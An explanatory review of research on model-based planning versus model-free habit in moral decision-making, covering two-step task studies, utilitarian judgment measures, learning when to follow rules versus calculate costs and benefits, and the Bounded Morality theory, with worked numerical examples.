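A planner and a habit learner usually act alike, because an action that worked last time is often the best one to take again. The two-step task separates them by letting some actions succeed by accident, since a habit learner is more likely than a planner to repeat those actions. Researchers have used the task to test the theory that habit makes people refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, while planning favours pushing him.

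### Learning from an accident

Suppose a participant has to choose between two pictures, A and B. Picture A leads to a blue room 70% of the time (the common transition) and to a yellow room 30% of the time (the rare transition). Picture B usually leads to the yellow room and rarely to the blue one. In either room, a stranger may get an electric shock. The chance of a shock in each room drifts slowly, so the participant has to keep learning which room is safer. Many versions of the task add a second choice inside the room.

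The participant picks picture A and ends up in the yellow room by a rare transition, and the stranger gets no shock. A habit learner now values A more and picks it again. A planner values the yellow room more and switches to picture B, which is more likely to lead there.

| Last trial | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| No shock after a common transition | Repeats | Repeats |
| No shock after a rare transition | Repeats | Switches |
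| Shock after a common transition | Switches | Switches |
| Shock after a rare transition | Switches | Repeats |

The habit learner responds only to the outcome, while the planner responds to the combination of outcome and transition. Researchers therefore take two measurements. If people repeat a choice more often after good outcomes than after bad ones, whatever the transition, that is the mark of habit. If the outcome affects them differently after common and rare transitions, in the way the table shows, that is the mark of planning. People usually show both, so modellers mix the two kinds of value:

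Q(a) = ω × Q(a, planning) + (1 − ω) × Q(a, habit)

The weight ω (omega) is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure habit learner. Morris and Cushman point out that the formula does not specify whether people combine both values on every trial or alternate between the two systems.

Suppose all values start at 0, sparing the stranger is worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. After the lucky accident, the yellow room has a value of 0.5. The planning value is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for A and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for B, while the habit value is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. With ω at 0.5, A scores 0.325 and B scores 0.175, so the participant is more likely to repeat A. B scores higher than A only if ω is above about 0.71.

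### Shocks for oneself or a stranger

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) asked whether people rely more on habit when someone else will suffer from their mistakes. Each participant was paired with a stranger, whom they met only by waving from the other side of a door, with gloves on to hide who they were. In a brain scanner, each participant then made up to 272 first-stage choices, half for themselves and half for the stranger. Nobody received shocks during the scan, but the researchers had told participants that afterwards each person would receive 10% of the shocks accumulated for them. The analysis covers 36 participants.

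Participants mixed planning and habit for both recipients, but their choices looked more habitual when the stranger was at risk. After a shock to the stranger, they abandoned their first choice more often than after a shock to themselves, whether the transition had been common or rare. When no shock occurred, the rates did not differ significantly. The average ω was 0.55 for participants' own shocks and 0.45 for the stranger's.

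That gap is modest. In the example above, with a softmax β of 3, a participant would repeat the lucky choice 59% of the time if ω were 0.55 and 64% if it were 0.45. The standardised difference between the two values of ω was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.74, so the true difference could be anything from negligible to fairly large.

A lower ω can mean more habit, less planning or both. The best-fitting model used the same β for both recipients, so it could represent a rise in habit only together with an equal fall in planning. The regression on repeated choices, which measured the two separately, showed stronger signs of habit for the stranger but no weaker signs of planning. The data favoured equal planning for both recipients by about five to one.

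This counts against the obvious rival explanation that people don't bother to think hard on a stranger's behalf, which would have reduced planning. Lockwood and colleagues add that participants took equally long to decide for both recipients and reacted more to the stranger's shocks, which makes inattention an unlikely explanation. Relying on habit also didn't leave the stranger worse off, since pure planners and pure habit learners accumulated about the same number of shocks in simulations of this version of the task.

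The result may not extend to other kinds of help. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026), 92 adults earned money for themselves or an anonymous future participant. Each trial showed one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to the red planet and the other always flew to the purple planet. A planner who finds treasure on the red planet can use that knowledge with either pair, but a habit learner has to learn about each pair separately. Planning therefore earns more in this version of the task.

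Here planning did fall, with a weight of 0.37 when participants played for themselves and 0.24 when they played for the stranger, while the weight on habit hardly changed. Participants earned an average of 662 points for themselves and 624 for the stranger. People who had shown more concern for others in a separate test had a somewhat smaller gap in planning (a correlation of −0.23). Huang and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to make a mental effort for strangers.

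A single ω would be lower for the stranger in both experiments, although habit rose in one and planning fell in the other. In a third experiment, reported in *Prosocial learning* (Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues, 2023), participants decided for someone who was present and evaluated their performance. According to Huang and colleagues, planning in that experiment did not differ significantly between choices for oneself and choices for the other person. The three studies differ in whether the outcome was pain or reward, whether planning improved the outcome and who the recipient was, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

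### Signals in the brain

Lockwood and colleagues also looked for brain activity that tracked prediction errors, the differences between the outcome and the stored value. Activity in the ventral striatum, which many studies link to learning from reward, tracked these errors about equally for both recipients. In a region of the thalamus that extended into the caudate, activity rose when the stranger unexpectedly escaped a shock but fell when the participant unexpectedly escaped one.

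Another area, the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, was more active when participants repeated a choice that had just spared the stranger than when they abandoned such a choice. It showed no such pattern for their own shocks. Participants with a stronger response there also showed a larger increase in habit when choosing for the stranger (a correlation of 0.36). When participants abandoned a choice that had spared the stranger, the area's activity was more closely coupled with that of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which other studies link to planning.

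These findings fit the behaviour only loosely. The behavioural difference appeared after shocks, whereas this difference in the cingulate appeared after outcomes without a shock. Lockwood and colleagues do not attribute the coupling to planning.

### Do planners give more utilitarian answers?

If planning supports sacrificing one person to save several, people who plan more in the two-step task should make more utilitarian judgments. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* by asking people who had done a two-step task months earlier to judge 20 dilemmas. The four samples had 302, 454, 198 and 142 people. Two samples had done a task with common and rare transitions, and two had done one like Huang and colleagues' spaceship task. In each pair, one sample's task was about collecting treasure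 and the other's was about giving shocks to imaginary people.

In an ordinary dilemma, someone may accept harm because they care a lot about the people it would save or because harming people doesn't bother them. To separate these, Patil and colleagues used dilemmas in pairs. One asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice animals to develop a life-saving drug, for example, and its partner asks the same about a skin cosmetic. A method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski developed turns the answers into two scores:

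utilitarian score = P(rejects trivial harm) − P(rejects useful harm)

harm-aversion score = P(rejects useful harm) / (1 − utilitarian score)

Suppose Ruth rejects nine of the ten trivial harms and four of the ten useful ones, while Frank rejects six of the trivial harms and four of the useful ones. They give the same number of utilitarian answers to the ordinary dilemmas. But Ruth has a utilitarian score of 0.5 and a harm-aversion score of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, while Frank's scores are 0.2 and 0.5. Ruth accepts harm when it achieves something, while Frank is less averse to harm in general.

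Patil and colleagues pooled the four two-step studies with questionnaires and reasoning tests from another 1,029 people. In the pooled data, people who reasoned more had higher utilitarian scores, but their harm-aversion scores were neither higher nor lower. Only some of the measures showed a significant link on their own. Patil and colleagues describe the support from the two-step tasks as modest and note that it varied with the version of the task. Weak links are easy to miss in samples of this size, because a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant with 142 people, and about 0.09 with 454.

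The pooled result supports the theory's claim that planning is associated with cost-benefit reasoning, but not its claim that aversion to harm comes from habit. If the second claim were true, people who relied more on habit should have had higher harm-aversion scores, and the pooled result did not show this.

Lockwood and colleagues found that participants who more strongly rejected harming innocent people for the greater good tended to be more habitual when the stranger was at risk (a correlation of 0.37). However, they measured this rejection on a single scale, so a person could score high either because they were strongly averse to harm or because they had little interest in the greater good. The analysis was also exploratory and used the same 36 people.

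Another of their exploratory results goes against the theory. Participants judged how wrong it would be to carry out 23 violent actions, which varied in how much suffering they would cause and how unpleasant they would feel to perform. Those who switched more readily after shocks to the stranger gave more weight to the victim's suffering, although the theory predicts that habit makes people sensitive to the unpleasantness of the action.

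"Habit" means different things in the two-step task and in the footbridge case. A habit learner in the two-step task reacts immediately to the last outcome and ignores how it came about. In the footbridge case, habit is supposed to make people ignore the five lives they could save because of values they stored years ago. Both kinds of habit are model-free, but someone may be prone to one and not the other.

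People who rely more on planning are not necessarily kinder. In *Proselfs depend more on model-based than model-free learning*, about 180 students did a task with uncertain transitions, in which their choices affected nobody else. The more self-interested students relied more on planning, while the more prosocial students relied more on habit.

### A dilemma as the first choice

Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) made the first choice a moral dilemma in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, because choosing between pictures or between spaceships is not a moral choice in itself. Participants imagined working for a railroad company as a runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens approached a junction. They could send it left towards a reservoir, where it might infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of its victims, or right onto a closed track, where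 it might kill a colleague. Their boss had told them always to obey track closures.

Sending the wagon to the reservoir follows the rules. Cost-benefit reasoning favours the closed track, but only because it has one expected death and the reservoir has two. The wagon went where the participant sent it 70% of the time, and a computer error sent it the other way 30% of the time. On either track, the chance that it then harmed nobody drifted between 25% and 75%.

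The analysis covers 130 people who each made 125 decisions. They chose the closed track 56% of the time. The table shows how often they repeated their previous choice.

| | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Rare transition | 88.6% | 88.7% |

After a common transition, habit and planning both favour repeating a successful choice. After a rare one, habit still favours repeating it but planning favours switching, and in this experiment the two effects cancelled out almost exactly. Both effects were statistically significant, with an odds ratio of 1.08 for the outcome (habit) and 1.09 for its interaction with the transition (planning), where 1 would mean no effect.

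These ratios somewhat understate the contrast, because they appear to compare each outcome with the average of good and bad. Comparing good directly with bad after a common transition gives an odds ratio of 1.37, which means participants repeated their choice only about three more times in every hundred after a good outcome than after a bad one. They repeated their previous choice almost nine times out of ten whatever the outcome. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger a colleague has little reason to change their mind because the colleague jumped out of the way last time.

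Tahmasebi and colleagues also fitted the mixing formula to each person's choices. The average ω was 0.45, and 57% of participants were below 0.5. This average by itself is weak evidence that people use both planning and habit, because they fitted only the mixed model, without a pure planner or a pure habit learner for comparison. The fitting method also began by treating every ω from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the estimate would stay near 0.5 if a participant's choices contained little information about ω.

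The model also did not include a separate tendency to repeat the last choice, although Lockwood and colleagues' model did and repetition dominated the data. Tahmasebi and colleagues simulated choices with known weights and recovered those weights well, but their simulated participants also lacked this tendency, so the regression is better evidence.

### Plans that look like habits

The psychologists Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine have argued that the apparent habits in the two-step task are plans made of action sequences. People decide to tie their shoes and then run through the movements without deciding on each one. A participant might likewise choose "left, then left" as a unit, ignore the yellow room in between, and receive a reward. They learn only that "left, then left" led to a reward. A planner who knows only this repeats the sequence, even after a rare transition, and so looks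 like a habit learner.

Morris and Cushman noticed that this works only if all rewards look alike. If the final screen shows which room the reward came from, even someone acting automatically learns where they have been, and a planner will then switch. They simulated 1,000 planners that used action sequences. The planners looked habitual when the only possible results were "reward" and "no reward", but not when each path had its own result.

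They then gave 96 people a version in which each path led to a different number of points, from −5 to 5. Participants still showed the mark of habit, so action sequences can't fully explain it. But they also used action sequences. After a reward, they tended to repeat both of their choices even when the second one came up in a different room, and they made the second choice faster when they did.

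This reply doesn't necessarily apply to the moral experiments. Lockwood and colleagues' task had two choices in a row and only two results, shock or no shock, the design that Dezfouli and Balleine criticised. The wagon task is less open to this criticism because it has only one real choice and a poisoned reservoir is easy to tell from a dead colleague.

A planner can also look like a habit learner if it has the wrong world model. Suppose a participant believes that each picture leads wherever it led last time. After picking A, landing in the yellow room and sparing the stranger, this participant expects A to lead to the yellow room again and so picks A again. If the stranger got a shock there, the participant switches to B. These choices match the habit learner's in all four rows of the first table, even though the participant planned each one.

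Researchers try to prevent such misunderstandings with instructions and practice. Lockwood and colleagues told participants that the transition probabilities would stay fixed. Their model fitted choices for self and stranger equally well, so they argue that people were not using a different model for the stranger. This is only partly convincing, since a misunderstanding that affected both conditions would leave the fits equally good. Lockwood and colleagues accept that participants may have used something slightly more complex than a pure habit.

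Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) show in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that relatively small changes to the design can make a pure habit learner produce the pattern used to identify planning, so habit can also be mistaken for planning. Anyone who adapts the task therefore needs to simulate both kinds of learner on the new version. Tahmasebi and colleagues ran these simulations and found the expected patterns.

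Brain imaging offers some independent support for two systems. In a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Ding answers doubts about whether the model-free system exists with scans of many people, which showed both model-based and model-free learning signals. *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly* (2026) relates such signals in 179 people to differences in their behavior. But researchers find these signals by calculating what each type of learner would compute and looking for brain activity that matches, and a planner with an unusual world model might compute something similar to a model-free learner.

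### Stable traits and real dilemmas

ω may also not measure anything lasting about a person. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, examined how stable the task's measures are within and between sessions, and used response times as well as choices to improve them. An unreliable measure makes real correlations look weaker. For example, if the true correlation between planning and utilitarian judgment is 0.3, and reliability is 0.4 for the task and 0.8 for the dilemmas, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.17.

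Low reliability may be why Patil and colleagues found only weak links, given the months between the task and the dilemmas. Tahmasebi and colleagues, who found no link between ω and questionnaires about empathy, reflection and moral views, also mention it as a possible reason. Low reliability is less of a problem for comparisons of averages, such as the one between shocks to the participant and shocks to a stranger.

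People may also have little reason to plan in the original version of the task, where planning takes more effort without earning more. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports that people still mix both strategies in that version, and plan more in a version where planning is rewarded. We therefore can't use ω from one version to infer how much someone would plan when a life depended on it.

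The wagon task is also artificially repetitive, with 125 dilemmas in under an hour. Because the rule always went with the same track and the same key, participants may have been learning which of two keys to press rather than anything about morality. Tahmasebi and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain the results, because in an earlier experiment what people learned carried over to new dilemmas.

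In the theory, habits form through repeated experience. But the task measures what people learn in an hour, and a lifelong aversion to pushing people would have formed before they arrived.

### Changes with age

If moral judgment depends on planning, it should change as people's ability to plan develops and declines. *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan* (Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher, 2025) reviews evidence that the contribution of planning to learning grows through adolescence, peaks in adulthood and declines in old age.

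Some moral judgments follow the same curve with age. Young children and older adults tend to judge an action more by its outcome, while younger adults judge it more by the intention behind it. In one game, a player could accept or reject an offer of two coins out of ten. When the proposer could have offered an equal split, players of all ages rejected the offer. When the proposer had no fairer option, older adolescents accepted it more often than younger ones.

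The review interprets such changes as a shift from model-free to model-based choice. But working out what someone else could have done requires understanding other minds. That ability also improves in adolescence and tends to decline in old age, and the game doesn't separate it from planning. The review also associates planning with norms and habit with outcomes, whereas Cushman's theory associates planning with outcomes and habit with aversion to particular actions. The same change with age could therefore be evidence for one account and against the other.

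The ability to learn on other people's behalf seems to last into old age. Adults aged 60 to 80 were slower than younger adults to learn which choices earned rewards for themselves, but learned about as well as younger adults when the rewards went to someone else. Among adolescents, learning for others improved more with age than learning for oneself. The study of older adults used a task that required no planning, so it is still unknown whether they would learn as well for others on a task that did.

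Most of this research compares people of different ages at one point in time, so some of the age differences may come from the norms each generation grew up with. Following the same people for years with the same task would separate the effects of age from those of generation, if the task were reliable enough.

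## Learning when to calculate and when to follow a rule

The two-step task measures how much people rely on planning and on habit, but it doesn't show how they come to trust one way of deciding over another. In moral decisions, people often choose between working out the consequences and following a rule, and either method can lead them to a bad decision.

Suppose Ruth has promised Sam not to tell anyone that he is ill, and now wonders whether to tell his sister. Telling her would be worth 10 if the sister helped and −20 if Sam felt betrayed, while staying silent would be worth 0. Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that it would go well, so she values telling at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and breaks her promise. If the true chance is 60%, the value is −2, and she should have followed the rule of keeping promises. But if Sam collapses and a paramedic asks about his health, Ruth would stay silent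 under that rule when she ought to speak.

### Why not always calculate?

*The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) lists the problems with calculating expected value in everyday life. People often don't know all their options, what each might lead to, or how likely and how good or bad those results would be. Finding out can take more time than the decision justifies. Someone who walks to work for months while researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy loses more time than the better bicycle could save. People also make mistakes when they hurry, and they underestimate the harm their own plans do to others.

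The last problem is that calculating can undermine trust. If Sam knew that Ruth kept promises only when she calculated that she should, and that her calculations were biased in her own favour, he would tell her nothing. Hooker reports that nearly all consequentialists, who judge right and wrong by results, therefore recommend following familiar rules most of the time.

An agent could calculate when calculating is worthwhile, but *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* points out that finding the best way to think itself takes a lot of computation. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a method that takes less, which is to give control to whichever system is less uncertain at the moment. People do seem to respond to uncertainty. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, a study with no moral content, participants planned more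 as the task became more complex, but fell back on model-free choice when complexity and uncertainty were both high.

An agent can also learn from experience which way of thinking works. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a model by Lieder and Griffiths in which the agent chooses among strategies instead of actions and learns to predict which strategy suits each type of problem.

### A strategy is not an ethical theory

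In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) apply this idea to moral choice. They begin by distinguishing decision strategies, which are ways of reaching a decision, from ethical theories, which are accounts of what makes a decision right.

Their example is the play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot uses cost-benefit reasoning to decide to shoot down a hijacked plane with 164 people on board because it is heading for a stadium that holds 70,000. If the passengers were about to overpower the hijackers, the shooting did more harm than good, and a utilitarian who judges acts by their actual results should call it wrong. In that case, a pilot who always obeyed a rule against shooting down airliners would have done better by the utilitarian standard without calculating anything.

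Following a rule can therefore fit more than one moral theory, since the rule may be a shortcut to good results or, as contractualists suggest, to what people would agree to. For this reason, Maier and colleagues speak of a "rule option" and a "cost-benefit option" rather than deontological and utilitarian choices. They use "cost-benefit reasoning" to mean comparing how many people the obvious outcomes would affect and how likely those outcomes are, since nobody could trace every indirect effect.

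### Two ways to learn about a strategy

Maier and colleagues call learning about strategies metacognitive moral learning, and they model it in two ways. The model-based version estimates the chance that each strategy turns out well. It represents what it knows about this chance with a beta distribution, a curve over all the values that an unknown probability could have. The average of the curve is

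chance of a good result = (a + good results) / (2a + all results)

where a sets how firmly the learner starts out believing that good and bad results are equally likely. The model-free version stores one value per strategy and updates it by prediction error:

Q ← Q + α × (rating − Q)

The rating is how good the learner thinks the result was, on a scale from −1 to 1. In both versions, softmax turns the two strategies' scores into the probability of using each.

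Suppose Ruth has used cost-benefit reasoning four times, with three good results and one bad, and has no experience of following rules. Let a be 1, α be 0.2 and the softmax β be 4. Following rules then has a 0.5 chance of a good result in the model-based version and a stored value of 0 in the model-free one. The table shows what each version learns about cost-benefit reasoning, and how likely Ruth is to use it next time.

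| Ratings, in order | Chance of a good result | Uses it again (model-based) | Stored value | Uses it again (model-free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.67 | 66% | 0.19 | 68% |
| −1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 66% | 0.39 | 82% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −1 | 0.67 | 66% | −0.12 | 38% |

The model-based learner only counts results, so neither their order nor their size matters. The model-free learner gives more weight to recent results, and after three small successes and a disaster it disfavors cost-benefit reasoning. This is the reverse of what one would expect, because a good planner would take into account how bad the disaster was. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions differ in this respect as well as in the kind of learning, which makes it hard to say why one fits people better than the other.

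Neither learner should be very confident after four results, because a strategy that works only half the time will produce at least three good results 31% of the time.

### Thirteen dilemmas with endings

To test whether people learn this way, Maier and colleagues gave participants 13 dilemmas adapted from real events and told them after each choice how it had turned out. For one group, the cost-benefit option always ended well and the rule option badly, and for the other group the outcomes were reversed.

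In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen with fear is blocking the only ladder to the deck. In the group where cost-benefit reasoning succeeds, pushing him off lets the others climb to safety, and everybody dies if he is left there. In the group where rules succeed, if the participant refuses to push him, the man loses his grip and falls, and the others escape. If the participant pushes him, his foot catches the ladder and pulls it down, and nobody gets out.

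Experiment 1 split 387 participants into a group for whom cost-benefit reasoning succeeded and a group for whom following rules succeeded. Between the first dilemma and the last, the share choosing cost-benefit reasoning rose from 51.8% to 68.2% in the first group and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% in the second. Afterwards, the first group also agreed more with general statements in favour of harming some people to help more, by 0.56 standard deviations. Participants' choices changed more than their ratings of how right each action was.

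These shifts may have a simpler explanation. In eight of the 13 dilemmas, participants chose whether to take the cost-benefit action, such as pushing the man. In the other five, they chose whether to take the action that follows a rule, such as quitting a job that involves animal experiments. Someone in the rule group who learned only that acting tends to end badly would refuse to act every time, and so pick the rule option in eight dilemmas without having learned anything about rules.

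### Learning about strategies or about acting

Experiment 2 (380 participants) replicated the main result. Maier and colleagues used its data to compare models of learning about strategies with models of learning about whether to act. They fitted model-based and model-free versions of each, as well as models without learning. They made the same comparison in Experiment 3 (834 participants) and Experiment 4 (727 participants). The table gives the estimated share of participants whom each family of models described best.

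| Group and experiment | Learned about strategies | Learned about acting | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit succeeds, 2 | 89.4% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Cost-benefit succeeds, 3 | 92.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Cost-benefit succeeds, 4 | 85.5% | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| Rules succeed, 2 | 27.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| Rules succeed, 3 | 35.8% | 60.8% | 3.4% |
| Rules succeed, 4 | 41.9% | 53.5% | 4.6% |

So the simpler explanation is probably right for most people in the rule group but not for most of the others. Maier and colleagues suggest that the groups differ because there is one cost-benefit strategy but many rules. The relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next, and someone who learns that telling the truth works out well has no reason to apply that lesson to a dilemma about killing. They propose repeating the experiment with a single rule throughout.

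The model-based version fitted most of the participants who learned about strategies. In Experiment 2, participants also estimated how two new dilemmas would turn out. On a 100-point scale, the group that had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed rated a cost-benefit action about 8 points more likely to end well than doing nothing, while the other group rated it about 5 points less likely. These ratings suggest that participants had learned probabilities, but people who had merely come to like a strategy might also predict good results from it when asked.

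In the test for model-free learning, the two groups were equally distressed when they imagined firing a fake gun at a fellow actor. This is weak evidence against model-free learning, since a stored value for "following rules" does not necessarily change how it feels to pull a particular trigger. Tahmasebi and colleagues found signs of both kinds of learning in a design that separates them better.

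### Real money and a second laboratory

If people learn about strategies, what they learn should carry over to choices unlike the dilemmas. In Experiment 2, participants divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supports conventional research. Participants who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 in the other group. The difference was barely statistically significant.

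Experiment 3 used three such pairs of charities and twice as many people. The difference in donations was not significant across all participants, but it was clear among those whose earlier choices gave strong evidence of learning about strategies, as the theory predicts.

Participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and gone along with it. Maier and colleagues therefore presented Experiment 4 as two unrelated studies. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the dilemmas, and a researcher at University College London ran the donations and attitude questions, on average two hours later. Maier and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of participants who thought they had met the same experimenters before. Strategy learners from the two groups again differed in both attitudes and donations, so a wish to please the experimenters is unlikely to explain the difference.

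Focusing on strategy learners creates another problem, though, because it may select people for preferences they already had. Someone who has always preferred cost-benefit reasoning and chooses it 13 times can look much like a fast learner in the group where it succeeds, but looks like someone who failed to learn in the other group. The apparent strategy learners may therefore include people who already favoured cost-benefit reasoning in one group and people who already favoured rules in the other. These people would donate differently even if the dilemmas had taught them nothing. The no-learning models should identify some of them, but perhaps not all.

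Random assignment protects a comparison from bias only if the comparison includes every participant. By that standard, the change in attitudes is well supported because it appeared across all participants in Experiments 1 to 3, but the change in donations is not well supported.

### Who decides what went well?

The experimenters wrote the endings, printed the good ones in green and the bad ones in red, and made each strategy succeed or fail every time. The experiments therefore can't show whether calculating or following rules works better in real life, and Maier and colleagues don't claim that they can.

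A more serious worry is that the experimenters also decided what counts as success. They partly addressed this by having participants rate every outcome from −100 to 100 and using those ratings in the learning models. They had also checked in a pilot study that people saw the good endings as good and the bad ones as bad.

But the question was "How good or bad is this outcome?", whereas the theory says that people learn from judging their decision. A bad decision can have a good outcome, as when someone drives drunk and gets home safely. Philosophers call this moral luck, and Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, ask whether people judge lucky and unlucky agents differently when they reflect. In Experiment 4, 61% of participants said that the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had decided rightly, but the other 39% may have had doubts.

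What people learn also depends on whose outcomes they notice. Suppose Ruth makes a decision that benefits her colleagues by 10 and harms some strangers by 15. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value of the strategy she used rises from 0 to 2 if she thinks only of her colleagues, but falls to −1 if she also considers the strangers. *Selective Attention Can Bias Prosocial Learning From Consequences* reports this kind of effect. Participants who attended to how a decision had affected distant people became less biased towards their own group, while attending to their own group could make them more biased. Lieder (2026), in *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, adds that guiding people through structured reflection on the most important consequences reduces the bias in attention.

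The same issue would arise for a machine. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* proposes that artificial agents could learn in this way how much weight to give to rules, but its experiment was on people. Such an agent would learn to rely on whichever strategy pleased the people who rated its results, even if they had overlooked some of those results.

### Should outcomes change a principle?

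Whether Ruth should learn from a broken promise that turned out well depends on why she keeps promises. If she keeps them because that usually leads to better results, each result is evidence about the rule, and she would be foolish to ignore it.

If someone thinks that breaking a promise is wrong in itself, the result is irrelevant to that judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, the most familiar deontological theories hold that some choices are forbidden however good their consequences. On such a view, one can learn nothing from the ferry dilemma about whether to push the man. In the version where the rule succeeds, he dies anyway and the others live, so the ending rewards the rule for producing the outcome a cost-benefit reasoner would have wanted.

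The models without learning fitted few people, but this does not justify Maier and colleagues' conclusion that at most about 5% of people are strict deontologists. In Experiment 1, after 12 dilemmas in which the rule option always ended badly, 31.8% of the cost-benefit group still chose it in the last one. Someone can also refuse to kill on principle but learn from results whether to buy stolen records that would convict tax evaders, so one set of choices would show both learning and a fixed principle. People may also treat an imaginary dilemma as a puzzle with a right answer, which they would not do with a real one.

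The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that many people who choose the rule option are not committed to following the rule in every case. A single choice in a dilemma is therefore poor evidence of which ethical theory someone holds.

### How many people and how many steps

An agent that decides to calculate still has to choose whom to consider and how far to look ahead. Bounded Morality, the theory by Kanwal and colleagues that includes the example of the moderator trying to reduce polarisation, treats these as competing uses of one budget. Breadth, b, is the number of parties the planner represents separately plus the number of links between them. Depth, H, is the number of steps it simulates. In their simplest model, a plan has to satisfy

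c₁ × b + c₂ × b × Hᵖ ≤ budget

where c₁ is the computation needed to represent each party or link, c₂ sets the computation needed to simulate it, and p, which is at least 1, sets how quickly that grows with depth. The more parties a planner keeps apart, the less far ahead it can look.

Moral regret measures a limited planner's failures. It is the long-run value of the best plan, which an unlimited planner would find, minus the long-run value of the plan the limited planner chooses.

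The moderator deals with two extremists, two moderates and a connector. They have six links between them, so representing everyone separately takes a breadth of 11. Over the long run, sanctioning only the extremists scores −0.63, while sanctioning the connector as well scores −0.96 because resentment spreads from the connector. We set c₁, c₂ and p to 1 and the budget to 55, and count only the links between groups.

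| What the moderator represents | Breadth | Steps ahead | Whom it sanctions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five people | 11 | 4 | Extremists and connector | 0.32 |
| Extremists, connector and moderates | 5 | 10 | Extremists | 0 |
| Extremists with connector, and moderates | 3 | 17 | Extremists and connector | 0.32 |

The moderator that represents everyone lacks the computation to plan as far ahead as the backlash. Over four steps, sanctioning all three people scores −0.27 with the published parameters, higher than the −0.43 for sanctioning only the extremists. The moderator with the coarsest representation could predict the backlash but can't avoid it, even by planning further ahead, because it has to treat the connector and the extremists alike. The middle representation works because it drops only distinctions that don't matter here.

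Kanwal and colleagues define moral progress as lowering average regret without increasing the budget, for instance by learning which distinctions to drop. Rules can help by removing plans before the search begins. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, a rule against three of the actions cuts the number of sequences from 100,000 to 16,807. Kanwal and colleagues describe virtue ethics as the extreme case, with a search depth of 0, in which the agent acts immediately from dispositions it acquired earlier.

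The theory explains that people may follow rules because a search is too large, but it leaves out the other reason, that their predictions may be wrong, because its planners always simulate the world correctly. If each simulated step had a 10% chance of being wrong, a four-step prediction would be right 66% of the time and a ten-step prediction only 35%. Looking further ahead might then make the moderator's decisions worse. Ruth made this kind of mistake about Sam's sister, and more computation would not have corrected it.

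Bounded Morality also has no human data of its own. Kanwal and colleagues cite other people's findings, such as that people often reason more simply when they consider more individuals, but those findings don't test the budget formula or show that people reduce regret. That would be hard to test in real dilemmas, because nobody can work out what an unlimited planner would do. The best plan is known in a small artificial problem like the moderator's, so an experimenter could give people a series of such problems, show them how each decision turned out, and see whether they learn whom to keep apart and how far to look.
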